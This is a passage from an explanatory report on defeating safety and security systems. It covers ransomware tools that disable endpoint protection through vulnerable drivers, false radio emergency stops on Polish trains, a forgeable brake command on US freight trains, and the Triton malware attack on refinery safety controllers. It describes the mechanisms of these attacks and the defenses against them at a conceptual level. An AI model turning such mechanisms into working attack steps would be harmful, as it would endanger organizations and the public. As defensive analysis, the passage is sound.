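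That rule fits tamper protection badly, because the feature is meant to withstand someone who has administrator rights. The rule is sensible for most software, since an administrator can do nearly anything on a computer anyway.

### ESET's count of the tools

Security researchers call a tool that disables endpoint protection an "EDR killer". In March 2026 ESET published a study of almost 90 EDR killers that criminals were actively using. The study drew on ESET's own investigations of attacks and on telemetry, the data its products send back from customers' computers, so its figures cover only what one company could see. Even so, ESET found that practically every ransomware gang, large or small, used these tools.

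| Type of tool | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a vulnerable driver | 54 | Acts on the security product from the kernel |
| Anti-rootkit utility or other free software | 15 | Uses a legitimate program to terminate protected processes |
| Script | 7 | Uses Windows' own administrative tools |
| Malicious driver, or no driver at all | No separate count | Acts from the kernel with a driver written for the attack, or cuts off or suspends the security product |

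The 54 driver-based tools abused only 35 different drivers. For 24 of the tools, ESET knew of no published demonstration for the developers to copy, so it concluded that they had written most of each tool themselves.

Anti-rootkit utilities date from a time when rootkits, malware that hides in the kernel, were common. Removing a rootkit requires kernel access, so these utilities came with their own drivers. Many also have a simple graphical interface, so a criminal with little technical skill can now use them to terminate a security product.

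Scripts are cruder, and ESET mostly associates them with less skilled attackers. Some restart the computer in Safe Mode, where Windows loads only essential components and usually leaves out the security software. Few gangs do this, because a restart is conspicuous and might go wrong on an unfamiliar machine.

The driverless tools, a small but growing group, leave the security product running but interfere with something it needs. One kind blocks the sensor's connection, so alerts never reach the console. Another makes the product hang. Ransomware gangs adopted some of these tools within days of their publication.

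### Why gangs buy a separate tool

ESET found that few ransomware gangs disguise the encryptor, the program that encrypts the files. Gangs release new versions frequently and would have to disguise each one, and no disguise hides the sudden change to thousands of files. It is easier to disable the security product first and then run an undisguised encryptor. Developers now focus on disguising the EDR killer, the tool that disables the security product, because it has to get past that product while it is still working.

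Affiliates usually choose which EDR killer to use. In the common business model, a gang's operators write the encryptor and run the website where they publish stolen data. Affiliates rent these services, break into victims' networks and pay the operators a fee or a share of the ransom, typically 5 to 20 percent. A gang with many affiliates therefore uses many EDR killers. Most attackers take a published demonstration and change superficial parts but keep the code that exploits the driver. Others buy a finished product for hundreds to thousands of dollars.

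Warlock, a gang that develops its own tools, tries one EDR killer after another. It has brought dozens to a single intrusion and has abused at least nine drivers. Even if a security product defeats several of these tools, another may still disable it.

ESET strongly suspects that AI helped to write some of the tools. Its main example is a program from Warlock that prints a list of "Possible fixes" when something fails, as code from AI models often does, and tries several commonly abused drivers in turn instead of targeting one. ESET concedes that no forensic marker reliably separates AI-written code from human code, and a hurried human could have written this program. But the number of different tools is growing quickly while the set of abused drivers stays small, as one would expect if rewriting a known attack had become easy.

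### GentleKiller

The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that appeared in late 2025, supplies EDR killers to its affiliates along with the encryptor. By the first quarter of 2026 it was among the five most active gangs. ESET's *Killing me gently*, published in June 2026, describes the main tool, which the researchers named GentleKiller.

ESET first saw it in February 2026, in a folder named after the gang. The same folder then turned up in unrelated intrusions by different affiliates, which suggested that they had all received it from the operators. In May, someone leaked the gang's internal data, in which its leader talked openly about maintaining packages of EDR killers and providing them to affiliates.

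GentleKiller is a template with at least eight variants. Each poses as a different legitimate product and uses a different vulnerable or malicious driver, but the rest of the code barely changes. GentleKiller repeatedly searches for security programs and terminates them, including any that have restarted since the last search. The full list of targets has more than 400 process names. ESET used AI to match them to 48 products, and says the matching may contain minor errors. The list includes Microsoft Defender, ESET's own software and some backup programs.

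The operators can adopt a newly published exploit within days because they need to replace only the driver-specific part. They also collect other people's tools. ESET had believed that one of these, HexKiller, was exclusive to Warlock, and it does not know how the Gentlemen got it. The gang adds its own disguise to each finished program, which does not require the source code.

Affiliates of the Gentlemen keep 90 percent of the ransom and need little skill to disable endpoint protection, because the gang supplies its own EDR killer. Few gangs have done this so far. In its March study, ESET named only RansomHub, now defunct, as an operator that did.

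### Warnings from Singapore and the United States

In August 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on New Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Killer Tool* (2025) warned that at least eight ransomware groups were using what seemed to be a successor to RansomHub's tool. Each group had a customized build, which the agency took as a sign that they were sharing a common framework rather than passing around one leaked copy.

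The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that advises American state and local governments, warned about the ransomware gang Qilin in April 2026. Qilin was behind 24 percent of the ransomware incidents that those governments reported to CIS's information-sharing center in 2025. Cisco Talos had found that Qilin's tool contained a list of more than 300 endpoint detection and response (EDR) driver names. CIS also referred to 300 products, but one product can install several drivers, so the number of products is probably lower. The list covers most major vendors, and CIS told governments not to assume that their own product was immune.

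Both warnings describe a weakness in the set of drivers that Windows will accept. A security vendor could not fix it in its own product, and changing to another EDR product would not remove it.

### Blocking known bad drivers

Microsoft maintains a blocklist of drivers that Windows should refuse to load. The blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11. An intruder can't use a driver on the list, even one with a valid signature, if the block is already in place.

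Microsoft's list of blocked drivers is incomplete, partly on purpose. Blocking a driver can break the software or device that depends on it and in rare cases crash the computer, so Microsoft delays some blocks while manufacturers move their customers to repaired versions. Organizations that accept the risk can download a fuller list and enforce it themselves.

In April 2026, a Windows update blocked a vulnerable driver that several backup programs used. According to Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers*, the affected programs might still create backups but could fail to open them or restore from them. A company could have discovered this while recovering from ransomware. Microsoft kept the block in place and told users to update their backup software.

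A bigger weakness is how slowly Microsoft updates the blocklist. New versions usually come with major Windows releases, once or twice a year, with occasional updates in between, while the Gentlemen can use a newly published exploit within days. Microsoft offers a second set of rules that it updates more often. These rules keep applications from saving a known vulnerable driver to the disk, but they do not stop Windows from loading one that is already there.

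Attackers can also make a known driver look unfamiliar. According to ESET, Check Point showed in 2025 that attackers had produced more than 2,500 validly signed variants of a single driver by exploiting a weakness in how Windows checks signatures. In February 2026 the security company Huntress analyzed an attack that used a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked. Even a successful block comes very late. By the time intruders install a driver, they usually have high privileges and are seconds from starting the encryptor, and if one driver fails, they try another.

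An allowlist permits only approved drivers, and Microsoft recommends using one wherever an organization can manage it. It would stop many drivers that no blocklist contains. But someone has to approve every legitimate driver in advance, and an approved driver may later turn out to be flawed.

A Microsoft program begun in the early 2000s let outside certificate authorities issue signing certificates to driver publishers without any check on the security of their code. The program ended in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that Windows would stop trusting them by default from the April 2026 update, except for a list of reputable and widely used ones.

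Before Windows 11 enforces the new policy on a computer, it monitors which drivers the computer loads over at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. If the policy would block any of them, Windows leaves the policy off and begins the evaluation again. This keeps a company's equipment working if it depends on an old driver, but it also leaves the company's computers open to attacks through other old drivers. Even where the policy is active, a newer driver that passed Microsoft's checks can contain an undiscovered flaw.

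### Memory integrity

Memory integrity is a Windows feature that checks code before it can run in the kernel. The check uses the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, so an intruder who has reached the kernel still cannot easily switch the check off. Most new Windows 11 computers have memory integrity on by default. Microsoft enforces the driver blocklist wherever memory integrity is on, except on one old version of Windows Server.

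Memory integrity does little against a genuine driver that is not on the blocklist, since the driver's code is legitimate and passes the check. The intruder then has to do the damage without introducing new code. In a white paper on these attacks, Broadcom (2026) identifies the remaining gap as "data-only attacks", which change the data that the kernel's code relies on but not the code itself. The kernel's own properly signed code then does the damage. Memory integrity makes such an attack harder to write, but gangs can avoid that difficulty by buying their tools.

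### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft is also trying to get security companies to move their software out of the kernel, because of an accidental crash rather than an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a badly tested update that crashed Windows computers around the world, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) recounts. An error in an ordinary program usually ends only that program, but an error in the kernel can bring down the whole machine.

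The replacement, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on November 17, 2026. It lets products in user mode have Windows report and block events. Microsoft's *What's next* lists files, processes and the Windows registry among the areas the first release covers. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products using the platform before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne and others gave release dates in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expected a preview version of Defender in the first quarter of that year.

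The platform does not require anyone to give up kernel drivers. When Microsoft introduced an early version, David Weston, its head of operating system security, discussed the company's plans in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. The platform was then an optional alternative to kernel mode. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said in Microsoft's November announcement that the platform would "augment" CrowdStrike's kernel-level protection, which suggests the company will keep its driver.

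Moving security products out of the kernel would leave them with fewer privileges than an intruder who can still load a driver there, which limits the move's value as a defense against EDR killers. Windows would do more of the enforcement for these products, but the intruder would already have access to the Windows kernel. The move would probably help indirectly, because security companies that write fewer drivers will produce fewer flawed ones for attackers to exploit. Several of the drivers that ESET found in attackers' possession came from antivirus products. Attackers will still be able to use the old drivers until Microsoft blocks them.

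### Alerts when a sensor falls silent

A sensor's regular reports to its console serve as a keep-alive signal. If the reports stop, security staff can suspect tampering even though the sensor can no longer send an alert. Microsoft provides reports on the health of each device's sensor and raises alerts for tampering with its communication, attempts to stop it, and attempts against several devices at once.

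Raising an alert when an endpoint sensor stops reporting helps against tools that terminate the sensor, make it hang or block its connection. But laptops also stop reporting every day for harmless reasons, such as when their owners close them or board a plane. Waiting an hour before raising the alert would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also give an intruder another hour to act. Many machines stopping at once is better evidence of an attack, though by then the attack may be well advanced.

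Intruders can also use tools that leave the endpoint protection product running but cut off the notifications it receives from the kernel. The product may then continue to report normally because it is no longer notified of the intruder's activity.

ESET stresses that people conduct ransomware intrusions interactively and adapt when something fails, so detecting one step is of little use unless defenders respond at once. Defenders usually isolate a computer by sending an instruction to its sensor, but once attackers have disabled the sensor, staff have to cut the computer off at the network instead. An organization could automate this by disconnecting every computer whose sensor stops reporting, but an outage at the EDR provider would then disconnect all of them.

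### Monitoring from outside the machine

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises organizations to keep logging systems that do not depend on the endpoint sensor, such as network-based detection, central log servers and cloud-based monitoring. An intruder who controls a laptop's kernel can falsify anything the laptop reports from then on, but cannot change records the laptop has already sent elsewhere or traffic that a separate network device has recorded.

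Such records can reveal an attack before the encryption begins. ThaiCERT's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses GentleKiller Tool to Exploit Driver Vulnerabilities* suggests building detection rules from ESET's published list of GentleKiller's targets, and watching for unusual driver loading and for security programs that end abnormally. If the computer forwards log entries as they occur, it may send the entry for a newly installed driver before the attacker uses that driver.

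A network device cannot detect a computer encrypting its own disk, because that requires no network traffic. The Center for Internet Security also notes that Qilin's affiliates move between machines with legitimate remote management tools, which look like normal administration. A network device can disconnect a computer but cannot stop a program running on it. To do that, the defender needs software on the computer, which the intruder can also access.

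The outside monitor needs separate accounts as well as separate hardware. If a stolen administrator password also works on the log server, the intruder can log in there too.

### Protection that shares a machine with its adversary

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software has to be on the computer to see what programs do and stop them quickly, which also puts it within an intruder's reach. Its defenses rely on Windows to enforce the distinction between ordinary and protected programs, but an intruder who acts from the kernel controls the part of Windows that enforces it. Strengthening the EDR product's own protections doesn't solve this problem. Industrial plants have a similar problem, as the Triton attackers were able to reach a safety controller over the plant's network.

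Protections are harder to disable when they run farther from the attacker, but they can also detect and block less. Memory integrity, which runs one layer below the kernel, can block unapproved code but has little information to distinguish ransomware encrypting files from a backup program doing the same. A log server in another building is even safer, but it cannot stop anything on the laptop by itself. An organization that wants both visibility and safety needs protections in more than one place.

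Security software on the machine has the advantage of being fully operational when an EDR killer starts. ESET therefore recommends catching the tool before it loads a driver and treating driver blocking as the last resort. This works only when the product recognizes the tool, and developers who sell EDR killers work hard to disguise them.

Keeping administrator rights away from intruders also helps, since nearly all these attacks require them. Qilin most often gets in with stolen remote-access passwords, and the Center for Internet Security considers a second login factor the most effective single measure against that. In case every protection on the network fails, the Center advises governments to keep offline or unalterable backups and to practice restoring from them.

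## False emergency stops on Polish railways in 2023

In August 2023, people halted dozens of Polish trains by broadcasting a radio signal that made the trains brake. The signal worked no matter who sent it, so they did not have to break into anything, unlike ransomware gangs, which need administrator rights before they can disable endpoint protection.

### What radio-stop is for

Radio-stop is an emergency stop for a whole stretch of railway. A railway worker who sees a car stuck on a crossing, or two trains on the same track, can send one radio signal, which according to Radio Kielce halts the trains whose radios are working on the same channel as the signal. The worker does not have to find out which trains are nearby or contact each driver.

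The radio-stop signal does not identify its sender. The Polish cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik, quoted by Notes from Poland (2023), pointed out that the signal is unencrypted, requires no authentication, and has a public specification. Someone can misuse radio-stop unseen from some distance away, unlike a vandal who pulls the brake handle in a subway car.

### Five days in August

The first false stops happened during the night of Friday, August 25, near Szczecin in the northwest. PKP PLK, the state company that manages the tracks, reported delays to more than 20 services. Polish media said the signals had paralyzed traffic for hours, according to *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways* (Paganini, 2023). Between stop signals, someone reportedly played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the railway's radio channel. The Internal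 Security Agency (ABW) and the police began an investigation. Over the weekend, false signals were also reported elsewhere in the country.

At 7 a.m. on Sunday, August 27, a false signal stopped five trains at Łapy, on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. They set off again within minutes. At about noon another signal stopped five passenger trains on the line from Sokółka through Białystok to Szepietowo. An hour later police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, at an apartment in Białystok. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning and charged them with instilling a sense of threat and causing an imminent danger to land traffic. The older man was a police officer. His force suspended him at once and dismissed him the following Thursday, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023).

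The false stops continued after the arrests. Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of Poland's special services, said another had occurred while the two men were in custody (TVN24, *Investigation into series of train stoppages*, 2023). On August 29, false signals stopped 25 trains by 1 p.m. in the Łódź, Masovian, Opole and Pomeranian regions (Reuters, 2023). The average delay was seven minutes (TVN24, *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*), or about three hours in total.

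### Prank or sabotage

Polish officials suspected Russia early on. Żaryn told the Polish Press Agency that investigators were "ruling nothing out" and that Russia and Belarus had been trying for months to destabilize Poland. The country's railways carried much of the West's aid to Ukraine. Paweł Szefernaker, a deputy interior minister, linked the incidents to the parliamentary election due on October 15. Donald Tusk, then leader of the opposition, asked on whose instructions the police officer had acted.

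Niebezpiecznik thought the stops were most likely pranks. It objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had hacked into a system, and argued that people who used the term were helping to spread disinformation. Its only surprise was that nobody had thought of the prank sooner, given the tension on Poland's borders. On Monday it predicted more false stops because anyone could cause them, and there were 25 the next day.

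The anthem is weak evidence of who was responsible, because a prankster and a Russian agent would have had equally good reason to play it. After the arrests, Żaryn said there were no grounds "at this stage" to suggest that a foreign state had inspired the incidents, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Poland arrests two men in connection to railway hacking*. The charges covered only Sunday's signals around Białystok. Both suspects were in custody by Tuesday, so somebody else must have sent that day's signals. Copycats would explain the spread across the country at least as well as a coordinated operation.

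Officials still had reason to take the possibility of sabotage seriously. In November 2025 an explosion damaged the line from Warsaw to southeastern Poland, and Tusk, by then prime minister, blamed two Ukrainians whom he accused of working with Russian intelligence (Bahgat, 2025, *Poland says Ukrainians working for Russia behind rail blast*). That attack required explosives and people at the track. It shows that somebody was willing to sabotage Polish railways, but it is little evidence of who sent the radio signals two years earlier.

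### The trial and a later arrest

A court in Białystok ordered three months' detention for both men, who faced up to eight years in prison. The case took nearly two years to try. When the trial ended in the summer of 2025, one man faced three and a half years and the other faced one and a half, according to Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded* (2025). The court was due to announce its verdict within days.

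The false stops continued elsewhere. From March 2024, someone repeatedly halted trains on the railway bridges of Wrocław. On April 3, 2025, officers caught a 57-year-old man trying to stop another train, according to ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*. The search involved the security agency, military counterintelligence, the police cybercrime bureau, the railway guards and the telecommunications regulator.

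One man with a radio stopped trains for more than a year before anyone caught him, so the threat of arrest is a poor substitute for authentication. In 2023 the authorities planned to upgrade the railway's radio by 2025 and to rely on the unprotected system until then. The Wrocław case also shows that the weakness remained on at least some lines after that deadline.

### Whether anyone was in danger

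PKP PLK maintained throughout that the false signals did not affect safety. It said that radio-stop is separate from the system that controls traffic, and that a radio cannot change a signal or move a set of points. This is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could steer two trains into each other by radio. Accounts of the August incidents describe delays but no injuries, so the trains evidently responded to the emergency signals as they should.

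But the argument leaves out the harm hard braking can do to a train and the people in it. The summary of the Białystok trial describes sudden braking as a threat to passengers and cargo. Prosecutors charged the men with endangering traffic, and ABW said the man in Wrocław had risked a large-scale disaster. These claims are hard to reconcile with PKP PLK's account. The company had an interest in reassuring passengers, and investigators had an interest in a serious charge, but the record so far is closer to the company's account. A stop on a bridge is riskier than most, though, because passengers can't easily leave the train if something else goes wrong.

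The false stops interrupted service, though only briefly on most lines. For comparison, an accidental failure of electronic traffic control in March 2022 forced the withdrawal of 457 trains and delayed 1,328 more, often by over two hours. These figures come from *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil's account of an audit by the Supreme Audit Office, where she works.

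The audit also covered disturbances from unauthorized radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023, so the problem predated the August incidents. It found that the railway companies' procedures prepared them reasonably well to keep people safe in a crisis. The companies had drawn these up themselves under a 2017 agreement that the infrastructure minister never joined. The auditors were much more critical of the minister, whose crisis plan identified risks to road transport but none to rail. Zubrzycka-Wasil lists recommendations about plans, rules and cooperation between agencies, which might help a railway recover from a false stop but would not make false stops harder to cause.

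### The radio link at the end of American freight trains

American railroads have a similar weakness in a device that replaced the caboose, the crew car at the back of a freight train. The brakes work through an air pipe that runs the length of the train, and they brake harder the further the pressure drops. A unit at the rear attaches to the pipe and reports the pressure by radio to one in the locomotive (Federal Register, 1997). It reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if something changes, according to Trains' *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*.

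The rear unit can also apply the brakes from its end on command. This helps on a long train, where a blockage in the pipe could keep the locomotive's braking from reaching the last cars.

On July 10, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could forge this command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) lists both a sudden stop and brake failure as possible results of the flaw. CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

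The industry had long known that train brakes could be hacked over radio. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* relies mainly on the researcher Neil Smith's account of the history. Smith found the flaw in 2012 and spent several years, with help from a predecessor of CISA, trying to persuade the Association of American Railroads to fix it. The association, which maintains the standard for the radio link, rejected laboratory demonstrations and wanted proof from a real railroad, where a test could have caused the accident Smith was warning about. The *Boston Review* published his findings in 2016, and the association called the article inaccurate. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently and presented its technical details at a hacker conference in 2018. Smith submitted his findings again in 2024 and has since learned that someone first reported the problem to the association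 in 2005.

Smith said an attacker could cause derailments from far away or "shut down the entire national railway system". CISA's Chris Butera replied that an attacker would need access to the rail lines, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, so widespread attacks were unlikely without many people across the country. Butera is more convincing about a national shutdown, since each forged command reaches only trains within radio range. The Polish attackers used a much simpler signal and halted at most a few dozen trains in a day. His point about deep knowledge is weaker, because researchers have explained the protocol publicly for years. A single attacker beside a line could also still endanger a train.

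The association's public reply, printed in full in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, did not mention the flaw. In it, the association promised continued work on "next-generation" devices and cited its support for a federal project on vulnerabilities in railroad equipment. Owners of existing devices can do little while they wait. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says the flaw lies in the protocol and no software fix is planned. CISA's general advice about firewalls and private networks addresses attacks over the internet, which cannot reach this radio link.

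In April 2025 the wireless company Ondas (2025) announced that the association had chosen a standard for the new link that Ondas had helped develop. About 25,000 units in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains need an upgrade, and the work was due to begin in 2026. Smith estimated in CyberInsider that replacement would take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. On that schedule some trains would keep the old link into the early 2030s, more than 25 years after the first report. The cost estimate looks too high, because it comes to at least $100,000 per unit.

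### What authentication would cost in an emergency

Requiring a code for an emergency stop could easily kill more people than it protects. A train traveling at 120 kilometers an hour covers 33 meters every second. If a worker who sees a car on the tracks needs ten seconds to enter the code, the train travels another third of a kilometer before it begins to brake. A frightened person may also mistype or forget the code.

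Radio equipment could check the stop signal automatically instead. Each railway radio would hold a secret key and sign the signal when the worker pressed the button, much as Mozi's operators signed their commands. Equipment on each train would verify the signature in a fraction of a second, so the worker would notice no difference. An outsider with an ordinary transmitter could no longer stop trains.

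Even so, an automatic check will sometimes reject a genuine signal. A signed message is longer, so poor reception is more likely to garble it. Trains would also have to ignore old messages, or an attacker could record a real stop signal and play it back later. If trains checked when a message was sent, a radio whose clock had drifted might send signals that no train accepted. The railway would have to cancel the key of every stolen radio and keep the equipment on every train up to date, including trains from abroad. Staff might not discover a mistake in any of this until someone needed to stop a train.

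How reliable the check must be depends on how often people use the system. Suppose that staff send *N* genuine stop signals a year and the check wrongly rejects a fraction *q* of them, each at a cost *C*. If it also prevents *F* false stops a year, each costing *c*, it does more good than harm only when

*F* × *c* > *N* × *q* × *C*.

With 100 genuine signals a year, a check that fails once in 10,000 times would add one failed stop per century, and one that fails once in 100 times would add one per year. A typical false stop in Poland caused a delay of a few minutes, while a missed signal can cause a collision, so *C* is far larger than *c* and *q* has to be tiny.

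False stops can also cause harm beyond delays. After a run of pranks, dispatchers may assume that the next signal is also false and let trains move too soon. Authentication could prevent some collisions as well as delays by keeping the signal credible.

It would not stop an attacker from jamming the channel so that a genuine signal never arrived, or a worker with a valid radio from sending a false one. It would also be useless against a stop condition inside the train. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes a separate Polish case in which a maintenance company hired hackers to find out why trains it had serviced would not run. The hackers found software that immobilized a train under certain conditions, such as when it had spent more than ten days at a competitor's workshop, and they suspected the manufacturer of installing it.

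A railway could also let trains brake for every signal, signed or not, and use the signature only to decide when they can move again. After an unsigned signal, dispatchers would ask nearby staff and release the trains quickly if nobody reported a danger. After a signed one, the trains would wait until someone had inspected the line. Pranksters could still cause short delays, but the signature check could never keep a train from braking. For radio-stop this is probably the better choice, at least until a railway has years of evidence that its radios and trains almost never reject a genuine signal.

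The American link is easier to protect because a rear unit only needs to accept commands from its own locomotive, whereas radio-stop has to work between any railway radio and any nearby train. The crew could give both units a shared key and test the brake command before departure, so that most faults would show up while the train was standing in the yard.

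## The Triton attack on an industrial safety system

People often can't notice danger at an oil refinery quickly enough, so a separate set of computers monitors the process and shuts it down automatically. In 2017, intruders reached such computers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and altered them with malware now known as Triton. The intruders caused two unnecessary shutdowns, apparently by mistake. US prosecutors allege that they wanted to be able to prevent a shutdown during an emergency.

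### What a safety instrumented system does

A refinery's ordinary control system continuously adjusts temperatures, flows and pressures to keep production going, while its safety instrumented system intervenes only when a reading becomes dangerous. The safety system consists of sensors, controllers (small industrial computers) that compare the readings with fixed limits, and valves that cut off fuel or isolate part of the plant.

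In a gas furnace, for example, if the flame goes out while the gas keeps flowing, unburned gas collects and can explode. When a sensor detects that the flame is gone, the controller cuts the signal to a valve, which closes the gas line. No operator has to approve this. E&E News, an energy news outlet, compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker.

These valves are usually fail-safe. A spring pushes the valve shut, and the valve stays open only while the controller keeps sending a signal (the keep-alive principle). An intruder can therefore cause a false stop just by crashing the controller. Causing a failed stop is much harder, because the intruder has to keep the controller running normally while preventing it from responding to danger.

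The safety system should also be independent of the control system, so that one fault cannot both cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. Lecture notes from LMU Munich (2026) extend this rule to hardware, software, networks and staff, with different teams maintaining the two systems.

### Two-out-of-three voting

A single sensor or processor can break, so plants often install three and stop the process when any two detect danger. Suppose each channel (a sensor and the electronics that evaluate it) has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of tripping when nothing is wrong. Real equipment is far more reliable, but round numbers simplify the arithmetic. If the channels fail independently, the possible designs compare as follows.

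| Design | Failed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the plant | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two can stop the plant | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-channel figures follow the same reasoning as the pipeline with two shutoff valves. The probability is 0.01 × 0.01 for an error that both channels must make, and 1 − 0.99² for an error that either can make alone.

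With three channels, the system fails to stop only if at least two miss the danger. The chance that one particular pair misses it while the third works is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099. There are three such pairs, which gives 0.000297, and the chance that all three channels miss it adds 0.000001. The total is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent. In general, if each channel errs with probability *p*, the system errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same calculation applies to false stops, so both errors are more than 30 times rarer with three channels than with one.

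The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each had three processors that ran the same program and checked one another's results.

### Two shutdowns in 2017

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea whose owners include the oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the intrusion from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator passwords to reach the plant's network, and then a workstation where engineers programmed the safety controllers.

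On June 2 one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days.

The intruders kept their access for another two months and tested their programs several times. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4, six controllers began a safety shutdown. According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, these controllers protected the plant's burners and a sulfur recovery unit. Staff in the control room had seen nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant.

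Operations resumed on August 14. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown of the facility and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That figure is low for a complete shutdown, since the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year and would make that much in about one hour. E&E News reported that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

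This time the engineers searched more widely. They found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from each other. Saudi Aramco sent a team led by the security specialist Julian Gutmanis, who found the plant in a "state of panic" and could not at first rule out an insider. His team discovered the Triton files and a lot of other malware. Petro Rabigh then hired the American security company FireEye to remove the intruders.

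When the company added a second login step with codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers on file to receive the codes themselves. They also got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the attack, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

Gutmanis later criticized the June investigation in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), calling its scope "insufficient" and saying it had missed a chance to find the attackers. The assumption that a part had failed gave the intruders two more months. It was an understandable mistake, since safety equipment does sometimes trip for that reason, and a specialist asked to examine one controller will look for a broken part. A plant that investigates every unexplained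 false stop as a possible intrusion will waste some effort, but much less than it would lose by restarting with an intruder still inside.

### What the intruders wanted

In an assessment quoted by Security Affairs, FireEye's investigators concluded in December 2017 with "moderate confidence" that the attacker had inadvertently shut the plant down while developing the ability to cause physical damage. People involved in the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had apparently meant to keep their access and wait.

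The malware's design supports the view that the attackers wanted to do more than stop the plant. The malware could read and rewrite the controllers' code, and its developers had tailored it to the exact model and software version at Petro Rabigh. Stopping the plant would not have required anything so elaborate.

Disabling a safety system leads to an explosion only if something else in the plant goes wrong, either by accident or because the attacker interferes with the control system. Investigators believed that the intruders had breached Petro Rabigh's control system too, so they may have been able to do both. Gutmanis said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion.

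The public evidence does not show that Triton was built to kill, although Robert Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, called it "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", as SecurityWeek reported. Nobody has published a plan or an order to harm the plant, and the intruders may have wanted an option for a future conflict or a place to practice. But they kept working on a system whose main purpose is to prevent fatal accidents, even after they had tripped it once, so they were at best indifferent to the danger.

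### The indictment

Investigators first considered Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, because a group linked to the Iranian government had also probed Petro Rabigh's network. In October 2018 FireEye instead connected the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute in Moscow. Its evidence included an internet address registered to the institute, which someone had used to read public reports about Triton. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware.

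A US grand jury indicted one of the institute's employees, the programmer Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and the government unsealed the charges on March 24, 2022. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the Department of Justice alleges that Gladkikh and others designed Triton to make the plant's safety systems operate unsafely while appearing normal. It says that when he deployed the malware, it caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. It also accuses the group of trying and failing in 2018 to break into a US company with similar refineries.

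Gladkikh is charged with conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries a maximum of five. The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information. No court has tested the allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

### Why three processors did not keep the intruders out

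The calculation behind voting holds only if the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several channels together. For example, a technician might miscalibrate all three sensors, or a programmer might leave the same mistake in the software of all three processors.

Let *c* be the chance that such an event disables every channel. The chance of a failed stop is then

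*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *p* at 1 percent as before, a *c* of only 0.1 percent raises the chance of a failed stop from 0.03 to about 0.13 percent. If *c* is 1 percent, the chance is 1.03 percent, slightly worse than for a single channel with no common cause. Adding a fourth or fifth channel would not help, because the total can never fall below *c*.

An intruder can deliberately make redundant parts fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. All three processors in a Triconex controller run the program that engineers load from a workstation, so whoever controls the workstation can load the same malicious program onto all three. The processors will then produce the same wrong output. The intruder can also time the failure for an emergency, or create the emergency, whereas a random fault is unlikely to coincide with one. Safety calculations based on how often parts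 break therefore don't estimate this risk.

Redundancy in the controllers at Petro Rabigh exposed the intruders because the intruders had made a mistake. Idaho National Laboratory reports that responders found the controllers had shut down after the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. Without the check, the plant might have run for months on altered controllers. But the check tests whether the processors match, so an intruder who altered all three correctly would pass.

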